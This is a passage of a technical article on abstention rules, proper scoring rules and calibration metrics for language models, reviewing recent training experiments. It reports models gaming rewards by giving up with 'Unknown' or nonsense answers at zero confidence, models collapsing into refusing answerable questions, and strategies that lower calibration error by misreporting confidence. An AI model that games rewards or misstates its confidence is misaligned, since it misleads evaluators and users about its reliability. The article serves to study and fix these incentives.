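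The prompt also asked for "your best answer", which may have discouraged abstention. After all, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions when given no instructions. But when Wang and colleagues tried a second prompt that explicitly told models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, the models' behavior hardly changed.

They also applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence afterward. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score, rescaled to make different penalties comparable, from −0.537 to −0.087. All ten models improved, but their scores remained negative, so refusing every question would still have been better. Applying the right threshold doesn't help much when a model's stated confidence is badly inflated.

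Other experiments suggest that models respond more to the presence of a reward for abstaining than to the expected payoffs. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models the payoffs for correct answers, errors and abstentions, then asked for a forced guess after each abstention to see what the model had withheld. The table gives their results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA and, for each set of payoffs, the confidence above which answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining.

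| Payoffs: correct / wrong / abstain | Confidence needed to answer | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never worth answering | 78% | 68% |

Multiplying the penalty for errors by 100 had almost no effect, although it should have stopped the model from answering unless it was nearly certain. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a large effect, but still too small a one, since abstaining then earned 40 times as many points as a correct answer and the model should always have abstained. The penalty and reward versions of an open rubric are mathematically equivalent, but a model may not treat them that way.

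Plain instructions can also make models abstain too often. When Zong and colleagues simply told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%.

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice mathematics questions, so that abstaining was always the best reply. Among the questions each model had consistently answered correctly before the change, GPT-5 still picked a wrong option on 10% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19%.

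Raising the penalty from half a point to two points made little difference to the six models tested. Warning them that there might be no valid option helped much more, cutting GPT-5-mini's rate of wrong picks from 23.5% to 12.8%. The penalty result is only limited evidence that models ignore incentives, because a correct answer was worth 4 points. Even with the largest penalty, answering raised a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right was above 33%, so a model that mistakenly thought one of the remaining options was probably right would answer under all three penalties.

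### Training models to follow the rule

If prompting isn't enough, developers could train models to respond to the threshold. Moon fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a threshold absent from its training, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. A version trained on four thresholds behaved more sensibly, answering 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But this behavior wasn't robust, since the same version answered 93% of questions at the 75% threshold when Moon also asked it to reply in a few words.

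When the score itself is the reward in reinforcement learning, penalizing errors can train a model to refuse everything, including questions it can answer, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*.

In this kind of training, the model samples replies and each update makes higher-scoring replies more likely. Suppose the model answers a question with probability a, and its answer would be right with probability q. Its expected score is a[q − L(1 − q)]. Training does not change a directly. It changes an internal quantity v, with a = 1/(1 + e^−v), and the effect of v on the expected score is

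a(1 − a)[q − L(1 − q)]

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. A model that almost never answers therefore gets almost no push to start answering again, even on questions where answering would raise its expected score.

Developers usually also add a KL penalty, which pulls the model back toward its starting behavior. Che and colleagues prove that this pull on v contains the same factor, a(1 − a), as the reward signal, so the two fade together and the penalty cannot be relied on to prevent the collapse.

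The model has to reach that state first, and whether it does depends partly on the mix of questions. Suppose L is 4.5, which sets the threshold at 82%, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. Answering everything loses 1.475 points per question on average, abstaining on everything scores 0, and answering only the easier half scores 0.225. The large losses on hard questions push the model toward abstaining. Because the same parameters govern its decisions on all questions, it also becomes less likely to answer the easy ones. The average training score still rises from −1.475 toward 0, which looks like steady improvement to the developer.

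In the setting Che and colleagues analyze, the collapse requires three conditions: answering everything must lose points on average, the same parameters must control answering across questions, and abstention must be an action the model chooses during training. They tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a question mix that met the first condition. On 500 questions the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

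In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps and did not start again for about 6,000 steps.

Some training methods also change the penalty without the developer noticing. A common method samples a group of replies to each question and divides their scores by the group's standard deviation. When the model rarely answers, a group usually contains at most one answer, and the division preserves only the sign of its score. An error that should lose 4.5 points then counts the same as one that loses 1, so the confidence threshold for answering falls from 82% to 50%. Training would then encourage the model to answer when it is 60% sure, even though doing so loses points on average under the stated rule.

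Che and colleagues propose to fix this by training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, rather than to abstain. Training rewards both correct answers and a good Brier score. The deployer then shows only the answers whose confidence is above a chosen threshold. If the model reports a confidence near zero on a question it can answer, the Brier score still pushes that confidence strongly upward. With the same mix of questions, this method raised the smaller model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%.

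These experiments used one family of models, and the model chose between answering and refusing with a single token at the start of its reply. Che and colleagues did not test refusals in ordinary prose. They also read the model's confidence from its internal state instead of having it state a number. Other teams have trained models with a penalty of 1 and reduced errors without runaway refusal. This is consistent with the theory, because with a lower threshold or an easier mix of questions, answering everything can score better on average than refusing.

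### Testing the incentive and the model separately

A stated rule can give a model the correct incentive without the model following it, and a good score under the rule does not show that the model followed it. In Moon's tests, OLMo 2 32B averaged 0.33 points per question more than it would have earned by always abstaining. Yet it abstained on 40%, 36% and 37% of questions as the threshold rose from 50% to 75% to 90%. It scored well because its usual level of caution happened to suit the questions.

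The algebra shows that an open rubric rewards honest abstention, but an evaluator has to test whether a model follows the rubric by asking the same questions at several thresholds and keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. Moon recommends reporting how often the model abstains, whether its decisions change consistently with the threshold, and which questions it chooses to answer.

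## Rewards for stated confidence in training

Che and colleagues avoided runaway refusal by training a model to answer every question and report its confidence. If the answer is already fixed, any strictly proper score makes honest confidence the best one to report. In most training, though, the model also chooses the answer. A score for confidence is highest when the outcome is easy to predict, and the easiest outcome to predict is that a nonsense answer will be wrong. An auditor therefore has to check that the score is highest when the model gives its best answer and reports its honest confidence.

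### From thresholds to a scoring rule

Let q be the stated confidence, and let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose an evaluator applies the open rubric at every threshold t from 0 to 1, counting the answer when q is above t and recording an abstention otherwise. In the reward version of the rubric, an answer scores y and an abstention scores t. With equal weight on every threshold, the average score is

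qy + (1 − q²)/2

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2qy − q². Since y is either 0 or 1, this equals y − (q − y)², or one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives its training reward this way.

The averaging is also why the result is proper. Suppose a model believes its answer has a 60% chance of being right but states 90%. Its score doesn't change at thresholds below 60% or above 90%. At thresholds in between, the evaluator counts the answer when an abstention would have had a higher expected score, which lowers the expected score by the difference between the threshold and 60%. Averaged over all thresholds, the loss is 0.3²/2, or 0.045 points. For any belief p and stated confidence q, the loss is (q − p)²/2, which is zero only when the model reports its belief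 honestly.

Any weighting of thresholds that covers the whole range gives a strictly proper rule, so a developer who cares most about high-stakes uses can put more weight on high thresholds. Wu and colleagues also try weights concentrated near 0 and 1, which produce a version of the log score. Conversely, proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores, apart from a term that depends only on correctness. Moon credits this result to Mark Schervish's 1989 work, among others.

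The penalty and reward versions of the rubric favor the same reply at each threshold, but averaging each version across thresholds with equal weights gives different scoring rules. For an answer with stated confidence q, the averaged penalty version gives q if the answer is correct and q + ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence then scores about −3.6, compared with −0.98 under correctness minus Brier.

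### How two good scores can reward a wrong answer

A developer might want calibration to count for more or less than correctness. The general reward is

y − λ(q − y)²

where λ is the weight on the Brier score. The first term doesn't depend on q, so the honest confidence is still the best one for any given answer. With q equal to p, the expected reward is

p − λp(1 − p)

The slope of the expected reward with respect to p is 1 − λ + 2λp, which is never negative if λ is at most 1. At λ = 1 the expected reward is p², so an answer more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved this for λ = 1 in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and gave a general condition for other scoring rules.

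When λ is above 1 and p is small, increasing p lowers the average reward. At λ = 2, an answer with a 25% chance of being right earns −0.125 on average, while one with a 10% chance earns −0.08, so the worse answer earns more. A nonsense answer stated with zero confidence earns 0, which is more than either. An honest attempt earns more than nonsense only if its chance of being right is above 1 − 1/λ, which is 50% at λ = 2.

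Using the log score instead of the Brier score makes the problem worse. The expected reward with an honest confidence is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.3 this is 0.3 − 0.611, or about −0.31. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt under three reward functions.

| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus 2 × Brier | Correctness plus log score |
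|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (nonsense) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Under the log version, an honest attempt breaks even when its probability of being correct is about 0.648. Below that, the model does best by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. The gain from doing this peaks at about 0.31 points, when an honest attempt has a 27% chance of success. The flaw comes from the log score, since rewarding accuracy alone never makes a deliberate error the better choice. For any given answer, the expected log score is highest when the model states its honest confidence. But when the model also chooses the answer, one it knows is wrong gets a higher log score than one it is unsure about. The extra point for being correct outweighs this difference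 only above the break-even probability.

In this misreport, the model gives a nonsense answer instead of its best guess. Its stated confidence is accurate because the nonsense answer has no chance of being right, so a calibration measure would not detect the misreport.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that a proper reward never favors a less likely answer if, at the lowest possible confidence, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. This condition makes such rewards easy to audit. With a Brier penalty weighted by λ, a correct answer stated with zero confidence earns 1 − λ and a wrong one earns 0, so the condition holds only if λ is at most 1. With the log score, the reward for a correct answer falls without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero, so no fixed bonus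 for correctness is large enough to meet the condition.

A developer can still use the log score if they limit the range of confidences and reduce the score's weight. Tan and colleagues show that a weight of about 0.19 is safe if the confidence stays between 1/203 and 202/203. Limiting the range isn't enough by itself, since models in their experiments still gamed the log score at full weight even though the confidence could never go below 1/202.

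### Models that learned to give up

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with different rewards and measured its accuracy. BigMath and DeepMath are sets of math problems. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several passages, and the modified version removes two passages at random, which can make a question much harder.

| Training reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
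|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus 2 × Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The models learned to game the unsafe rewards by giving up, with replies such as "Unknown" and a confidence of 0. On the modified HotpotQA, doubling the Brier weight cut accuracy by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, relative to training on correctness alone. This matches the algebra, since the model gains most by giving up on questions it is unlikely to get right. On DeepMath, the model gave up on every problem, including easy ones it could otherwise have solved about half the time.

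But a model doesn't always learn to game the reward. Under the doubled weight, accuracy on hard BigMath problems barely changed, even though the model solved only about a third of them and would have received a higher reward by giving up on many. Tan and colleagues do not determine when gaming occurs.

A developer might want the doubled weight as a rule for abstention, since it rewards giving up when the chance of success is below 50%. However, the reward is the same for "Unknown" and for an invented answer with zero confidence, and the collapse on DeepMath shows that training may not stop at the intended threshold.

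Damani and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a toy task. The model had to predict the next draw from five options with unknown probabilities after seeing up to five earlier draws. When trained on correctness plus the log score, it gave an invalid option with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier score, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time. The prompt suggested the invalid reply for when the model was "really unsure", which made this strategy easy to find.

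With the log version, the model showed no gaming on the modified HotpotQA. It reached 59.5% accuracy, against 62.1% with the Brier version. But the test questions included all the relevant passages, so the test could have missed a model that gave up only when passages were missing.

Rewarding only calibration gives a model the strongest incentive to answer wrongly. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and continued training it with only the Brier score as the reward. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which earned a perfect Brier score with zero accuracy.

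### Accuracy and calibration under the safe reward

None of the experiments described here shows a model giving up on purpose at λ = 1. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions and, separately, on 15,000 mathematics problems. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems from AIME and the harder BeyondAIME. Each cell below compares training on correctness alone with training on correctness minus the Brier score. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Damani and colleagues measure it by grouping answers by confidence, while Wu and colleagues use a smoothed version.

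| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Mathematics (Damani and colleagues) | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| AIME 2024 (Wu and colleagues) | 70.5% → 75.5% | 0.22 → 0.03 |
| AIME 2025 (Wu and colleagues) | 60.8% → 62.1% | 0.30 → 0.08 |
| BeyondAIME (Wu and colleagues) | 36.1% → 39.5% | 0.56 → 0.18 |

Calibration improved greatly in every test, and accuracy changed little. I wouldn't read much into the accuracy gains, since BeyondAIME has only 100 problems.

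Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the instruction to analyze uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the model rewarded for correctness alone to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

Wu and colleagues had first tried using the open rubric as a training reward, with a different stated threshold for each question. The model refused about equally often at every threshold, and too often even when the threshold was zero. Averaging over thresholds avoids this problem because the model only has to state one number, and the evaluator applies the threshold.

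### How well calibration transfers

Damani and colleagues also tested their models on subjects absent from training. After training on HotpotQA, the average calibration error on six other question sets was 0.21 with the Brier score in the reward and 0.46 with a reward for correctness alone. The original model's error was 0.40, so training on correctness alone made calibration slightly worse. Accuracy was 56.2% with the Brier score and 53.9% without it. For the models trained on mathematics, the calibration error was 0.25 with the Brier score and 0.49 without it, but accuracy was slightly lower with it (50.9% against 52.5%).

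These errors are still large. The HotpotQA-trained model also gave inconsistent confidences on unfamiliar subjects. When it produced several answers to a question with only one correct answer, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

Wu and colleagues use results on SimpleQA to support their claim that calibration is a skill that transfers even where the model lacks knowledge. Training on mathematics cut their model's calibration error there from 0.82 to 0.46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but the model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 0% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.058 instead of 0.341 (lower is better). Training removed much of the model's overconfidence on SimpleQA, but its stated confidence was still far higher than its accuracy.

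### Does the safe reward cost accuracy?

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and found that rewarding correctness minus the Brier score gave noticeably lower accuracy than rewarding correctness alone. They attribute the drop to the updates made during training, not to the best outcome the reward allows. In an overconfident model, more confident replies also tend to be right more often, so an update that lowers average confidence by making confident replies rarer also makes correct replies rarer.

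The shape of the reward may also contribute. At λ = 1, raising the chance of a correct answer from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 when the reward is correctness alone. A model therefore has little incentive to improve on problems it almost never solves. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) raises the related concern that a correct answer stated with zero confidence earns no more than a wrong one. It tries λ = 1/3, at which going from 0% to 10% would add 0.07. Other papers, including *RL-ARC* (2026), keep λ at 1.

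A reward that is safe from gaming does not guarantee good accuracy either. Tan and colleagues also tested the equal-weight average of the penalty version, which meets their condition. It gave 33.1% accuracy on easy DeepMath problems, compared with 51.1% for correctness minus the Brier score.

Ma and colleagues solve this by rewarding the words of the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the words that state the confidence only for calibration. This also removes the incentive to give a nonsense answer, because a better confidence score no longer reinforces the answer. On five mathematics benchmarks, the method matched the accuracy of training on correctness alone and beat correctness minus Brier by 4.3%. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) separates the two differently, using a log score to train the model's confidence in an answer it has already given.

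Separation helped less in Damani and colleagues' tests. They took a model trained on correctness and applied the Brier score only to its uncertainty analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.08, compared with 0.03 when they trained both parts together.

Separating the rewards also doesn't make the confidence score proper. Tan and colleagues point out that Ma and colleagues use the absolute difference between the confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Absolute error against a single outcome rewards a model that is 70% sure for claiming certainty. If the error were measured against the average result of eight attempts, the same model would score best by stating 75%, so averaging reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests adding absolute error on a single outcome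 to the training reward, which would encourage the full exaggeration.

### Confidence the model never states

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, train models to answer from retrieved documents or abstain. They don't ask for a confidence. Instead, they use c, the average probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer, and reward answers with

2y − 1 − 0.5(c − y)²

This reward easily passes Tan and colleagues' check. At zero confidence, a correct answer earns 0.5 and a wrong one earns −1, so the reward never favors a deliberate error over an honest attempt.

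Abstentions earn between −0.5 and 0.5, and earn more when the model's other sampled answers to the same question are mostly wrong. A wrong answer can therefore raise the group's total reward. Eight abstentions earn 0 in total. Replacing one with a wrong answer lowers that reply's reward by 1 to 1.5 points but adds 0.25 to each of the other seven, or 1.75 altogether. The training method should not reinforce this, because it compares each reply with the others in its group and does not credit the wrong answer with the points it adds to them.

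Zhang and colleagues emphasize gains in precision, the share of attempted answers that are right, and in "truthfulness", the share of all replies that are right or abstentions. A model that refused every question would score 100% on truthfulness. Their figures can also be used to calculate how many questions each model answered correctly, as the table shows for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

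| Training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% |
| Fixed: 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

Compared with training on correctness alone, CalibraRL reduced errors by about three quarters but also reduced correct answers by almost half. Its net score was nearly equal to that of the fixed reward (14.4 against 14.3). Across three question sets, the two were also nearly equal for Llama (21.8 against 21.9), but CalibraRL scored higher for Qwen2.5-7B (20.9 against 15.4).

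The confidence term contributed little to these results. Removing it lowered the average net score by 0.4 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. Average calibration error was 31% lower in the trained models than in the original ones, but Zhang and colleagues measured it only on questions the models answered. Some of that improvement may come from the trained models declining questions on which they had been overconfident.

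Transfer depended on the training data. Llama models trained on Natural Questions or HotpotQA had positive net scores on the other two datasets. A model trained on TriviaQA scored 9.7 on Natural Questions but −1.4 on HotpotQA, slightly below the score for refusing every question.

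## Expected calibration error and its variants

The calibration errors in the training experiments were versions of *expected calibration error* (ECE), the usual measure of calibration, which averages the gap between the probabilities a model gives and how often its answers are correct. On a finite test, a model that gives the true probability for every answer can have a higher ECE than one that gives the same probability every time.

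### How to calculate it

Suppose a model states a probability for each of N questions. Group the questions by stated probability. If n_v questions received the probability v, and a share f_v of them turned out true, then

ECE = Σ (n_v / N) × |v − f_v|

where the sum runs over every probability the model used. When reports rarely repeat, most groups hold a single question, so evaluators usually sort reports into bins such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. With r_k as the average report in bin k, n_k as the number of questions in it and f_k as the share that turned out true,

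binned ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |r_k − f_k|

The *root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error* squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (n_k / N) × (r_k − f_k)² )

Suppose a model is 80% confident in 50 answers and 60% confident in another 50, and gets 30 right in each group. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10 and the RMS error is 0.14. The RMS error is higher because squaring gives more weight to large gaps.

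Binning can also hide errors. If a model states 0.61 for some answers and 0.69 for equally many others, both groups fall in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7. The first group could be right 50% of the time and the second 80%, and the bin would show no gap because its average confidence and its accuracy would both be 65%.

### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is probably the best-known benchmark that publishes a calibration error next to accuracy. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created it with outside experts, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the method. Models are prompted to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the answer key and extracts the confidence. If the reply doesn't include a confidence,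 o3-mini records 100%.

Scale Labs' public leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks 55 models by accuracy and lists an RMS calibration error for 53 of them. The table shows a selection, from GPT-4o to models from early 2026. The last column is 100% minus each model's accuracy, which is approximately the calibration error the model would have had if its stated confidence had always been 100%.

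| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 97% |

Calibration error has fallen a great deal since GPT-4o, but some of that fall comes from higher accuracy alone. A model that always gives 100% confidence becomes better calibrated whenever it gets more questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5 have almost the same calibration error, but Gemini's is only about 3 points lower than it would be if the model always gave 100% confidence, while GPT-5's is about 25 points lower. High accuracy does not require as much overconfidence as Gemini shows, since the model just above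 it on the leaderboard has nearly the same accuracy (46.5%) and the lowest calibration error listed (20%).

GPT-5 could have brought its calibration error close to zero by stating 25% confidence on every question. Even if the scoring code split those identical reports into groups of 100, chance differences between the groups would leave an error of only about 4%. Whether this would score better than an honest model depends on how the code forms its groups, but either way the reports wouldn't help users tell which answers to trust.

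These models are so overconfident that honest reporting would greatly reduce their calibration errors. The incentive to misreport matters more for models that are already well calibrated.

### An honest model can have the higher error

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions with independent outcomes, ten questions have a true probability of 0.05, ten of 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. An honest model estimates these probabilities correctly and reports its estimates. A second model reports 0.5 for every question.

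With ten equal bins, each of the honest model's reports has its own bin of ten questions. In the bin for 0.45, the observed frequency can be 0.4 or 0.5 but never 0.45, and it will often be further away. The average gap is 0.129 in that bin and 0.060 in the bin for 0.05. Averaging all ten bins gives the honest model an expected ECE of 0.104, all of it from chance.

The constant model has one group of 100 questions. On average, 50 turn out true, with a standard deviation of 4.1, so the average gap is 0.033. A third model that always outputs 0.55 is miscalibrated, but its expected ECE is about half the honest model's.

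| Report | Ten-bin ECE | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.104 | 0.129 | 0.1675 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.2500 |
| Always 0.55 | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.2525 |

Lower is better in every column. The figures are expected values, except in the RMS column, which gives the square root of the expected squared error. The honest model ranks last on both calibration measures but first on the Brier score, because the Brier score also rewards separating likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

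Expected ECE also depends on the number of bins. If the evaluator used five bins instead of ten, the honest model's expected ECE would fall to about 0.07 with no change in its reports, because each bin would hold more questions and its observed frequency would vary less by chance. The constant model gives the same report for every question, which has the same effect as using a single bin.

### Replacing every report with the average

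In this example, the constant model's ECE is no higher than the honest model's whichever questions turn out true, so its advantage does not depend on luck.

The honest model's ECE averages the absolute gaps across bins, so a bin with too many true outcomes and a bin with too few both add to the error. The constant model's ECE is the absolute value of the average signed gap, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. The absolute value of an average cannot exceed the average of the absolute values, so the constant model's ECE cannot exceed the honest model's.

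Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that the same holds much more widely. For any set of reports and outcomes, and a test of any size, replacing every report with the average report never increases the error, and for many outcomes it reduces it. This is true of every calibration measure known before their paper, including ECE, its binned and squared versions, and newer measures that avoid bins.

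If a model gives all its reports before learning any outcomes, some constant report is therefore always a best response under these measures. The model only needs a good estimate of its overall accuracy and can ignore everything it knows about individual questions.

Without bins, misreporting can greatly reduce the measured error. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, the true probabilities are random numbers between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest model's reports will almost certainly all be different, so each question forms its own group, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1. Every gap is then at least 1/3, and the average is about 0.48. A model that always reports 0.5 would have an average error of about 0.004 on 10,000 questions.

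This extreme case is more likely for confidence computed from token probabilities, which can take almost any value, than for confidence stated in whole percentages. Binning fixes it, but leaves the smaller incentive from the 100-question example.

### Canceling past errors

A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast has another way to lower the error. Haghtalab and colleagues show this with a sequence of T questions in blocks of three. The first question in each block is a fair coin flip, the second always turns out false (0), and the third always turns out true (1).

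An honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1 in every block. The reports of 0 and 1 are always right, but the coin flips rarely come out exactly half true. Of 300 questions, 100 are coin flips, and the number that come out true differs from 50 by about 4 on average. The average difference grows in proportion to √T.

A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 for the coin flip, then repeats 0.5 on whichever of the other two questions will balance it.

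| Coin flip | Honest reports | Strategic reports |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 |
| False | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |

If the flip turns out true, the forecaster says 0.5 for the question that is certain to be false, and if it turns out false, for the one that is certain to be true. Each block then has two reports of 0.5, one with a true outcome and one with a false outcome. The remaining report is exactly right, so the forecaster's calibration error is zero, even though it says 0.5 for a third of the questions when it knows the answer. Its average Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

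A small change makes ECE much worse. Suppose the first question in each block has a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, and this probability is different in every block. An honest forecaster then gives a different report on each of these questions, so each report adds at least 1/4 to the total error, which is therefore at least T/12. The strategic forecaster reports 0.5 on all of them and balances as before, so its error is still zero.

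The strategy also works without such convenient blocks, which are unusual. For independent outcomes whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, Haghtalab and colleagues give a method that almost eliminates the error under two measures that treat similar reports as nearly the same. With fair coin flips, the forecaster starts by saying 0.5 for heads. If more than half the flips have come up heads by the halfway point, the forecaster says slightly more than 0.5 until the errors roughly cancel, then starts again with the remaining flips. This forecaster's total error grows at most in proportion to (log T)^1.5, while an honest forecaster's grows in proportion to √T.

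Most benchmarks don't reveal the answer to one question before presenting the next, so a model can't use this strategy on them. The strategy is possible in live forecasting, where a model predicts a series of events and sees results as it goes.

### Measures that avoid bins

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to ECE, partly because a tiny change in a reported probability can move it to another bin and sharply change the ECE.

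The *smooth calibration error* multiplies each difference between outcome and report by a weight and adds up the products. The weights must lie between −1 and 1 and may change only gradually as the report changes. The measure uses the weights that give the largest total. Reports of 0.50 and 0.51 therefore get nearly equal weights and count almost as one group.

The *distance from calibration* is the smallest total change to the reports that would make them perfectly calibrated for the outcomes that occurred.

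*U-calibration* measures how badly the forecasts could serve someone who relies on them. It is the largest amount, across all bounded proper scoring rules, by which the forecaster scores worse than the best constant report chosen in hindsight.

Haghtalab and colleagues checked these measures and several others for three properties. A measure is *complete* if the average error of correct forecasts vanishes as the sample grows, and *sound* if the average error of wrong forecasts does not. The third property is *truthfulness*, and for each measure that lacks it, they found a sequence on which honest forecasts have a much larger error than strategic ones. The *truthfulness gap* is the difference between these two errors. The table gives total errors over T forecasts, so dividing by T gives the average.

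| Measure | Complete | Sound | Lowest strategic error | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE; maximum swap regret | Yes | Yes | 0 | Order T |
| Smooth calibration error; distance from calibration; interval calibration error; Laplace-kernel calibration error | Yes | Yes | 0 | Order √T |
| U-calibration | Yes | Yes | Bounded by a constant | Order √T |
| Proper scoring rules | No | Yes | Same as honest | Lowest possible |
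| Subsampled smooth calibration error | Yes | Yes | Within a constant factor of honest | Within a constant factor of the lowest |

Maximum swap regret is similar to U-calibration but stricter, because the hindsight comparison can choose a different replacement for each stated probability. Interval calibration error uses the most favorable bins but penalizes wide ones. The Laplace-kernel version resembles smooth calibration with a different set of weights. Haghtalab and colleagues designed the measure in the last row to remove most of the gap.

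The example for U-calibration has T/2 fair coin flips followed by T/2 questions that are certain to turn out true. The strategic forecaster predicts 5/8 for every flip, which is too high. It keeps predicting 5/8 on the certain questions until the overall frequency of true outcomes reaches 5/8, which takes about a third of those questions, and then predicts 1 for the rest.

### Why U-calibration rewards exaggerated doubt

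U-calibration can encourage misreporting even though it uses only proper scoring rules. Each rule rewards honesty if the evaluator picks it in advance. But under U-calibration, the evaluator picks the rule after seeing the outcomes, so the forecaster has a reason to prepare for the worst choice.

*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) gives an example with T events, half with a probability of 0.2 and half with 0.8. An honest forecaster's error is of order √T. A forecaster who reports 0.4 and 0.6 instead has an expected error that shrinks exponentially as T grows.

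Suppose each person takes a precaution only when the forecast is above a personal threshold. With honest forecasts, someone whose threshold is just above 0.2 skips the precaution for the less likely half of the events. Those events are quite likely, by chance, to happen slightly more than 20% of the time, in which case this person would have done better to take the precaution. U-calibration counts that loss because it scores forecasts at the threshold where they perform worst.

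Exaggerating doubt makes the forecaster less vulnerable to chance. When the forecaster says 0.4 for events with a true probability of 0.2, the same kind of bad luck would require more than 40% of them to happen. Of 1,000 events, 500 have this true probability, so about 100 of those should occur. More than 200 would have to occur, which is over 11 standard deviations above the mean.

The exaggerated forecasts still harm some people. Someone with a threshold of 0.3 would now take the precaution for all 1,000 events, including the 500 for which it isn't worthwhile. U-calibration does not count this harm because it compares the forecasts with a constant report, and a constant report of 0.5 would also have led this person to take every precaution.

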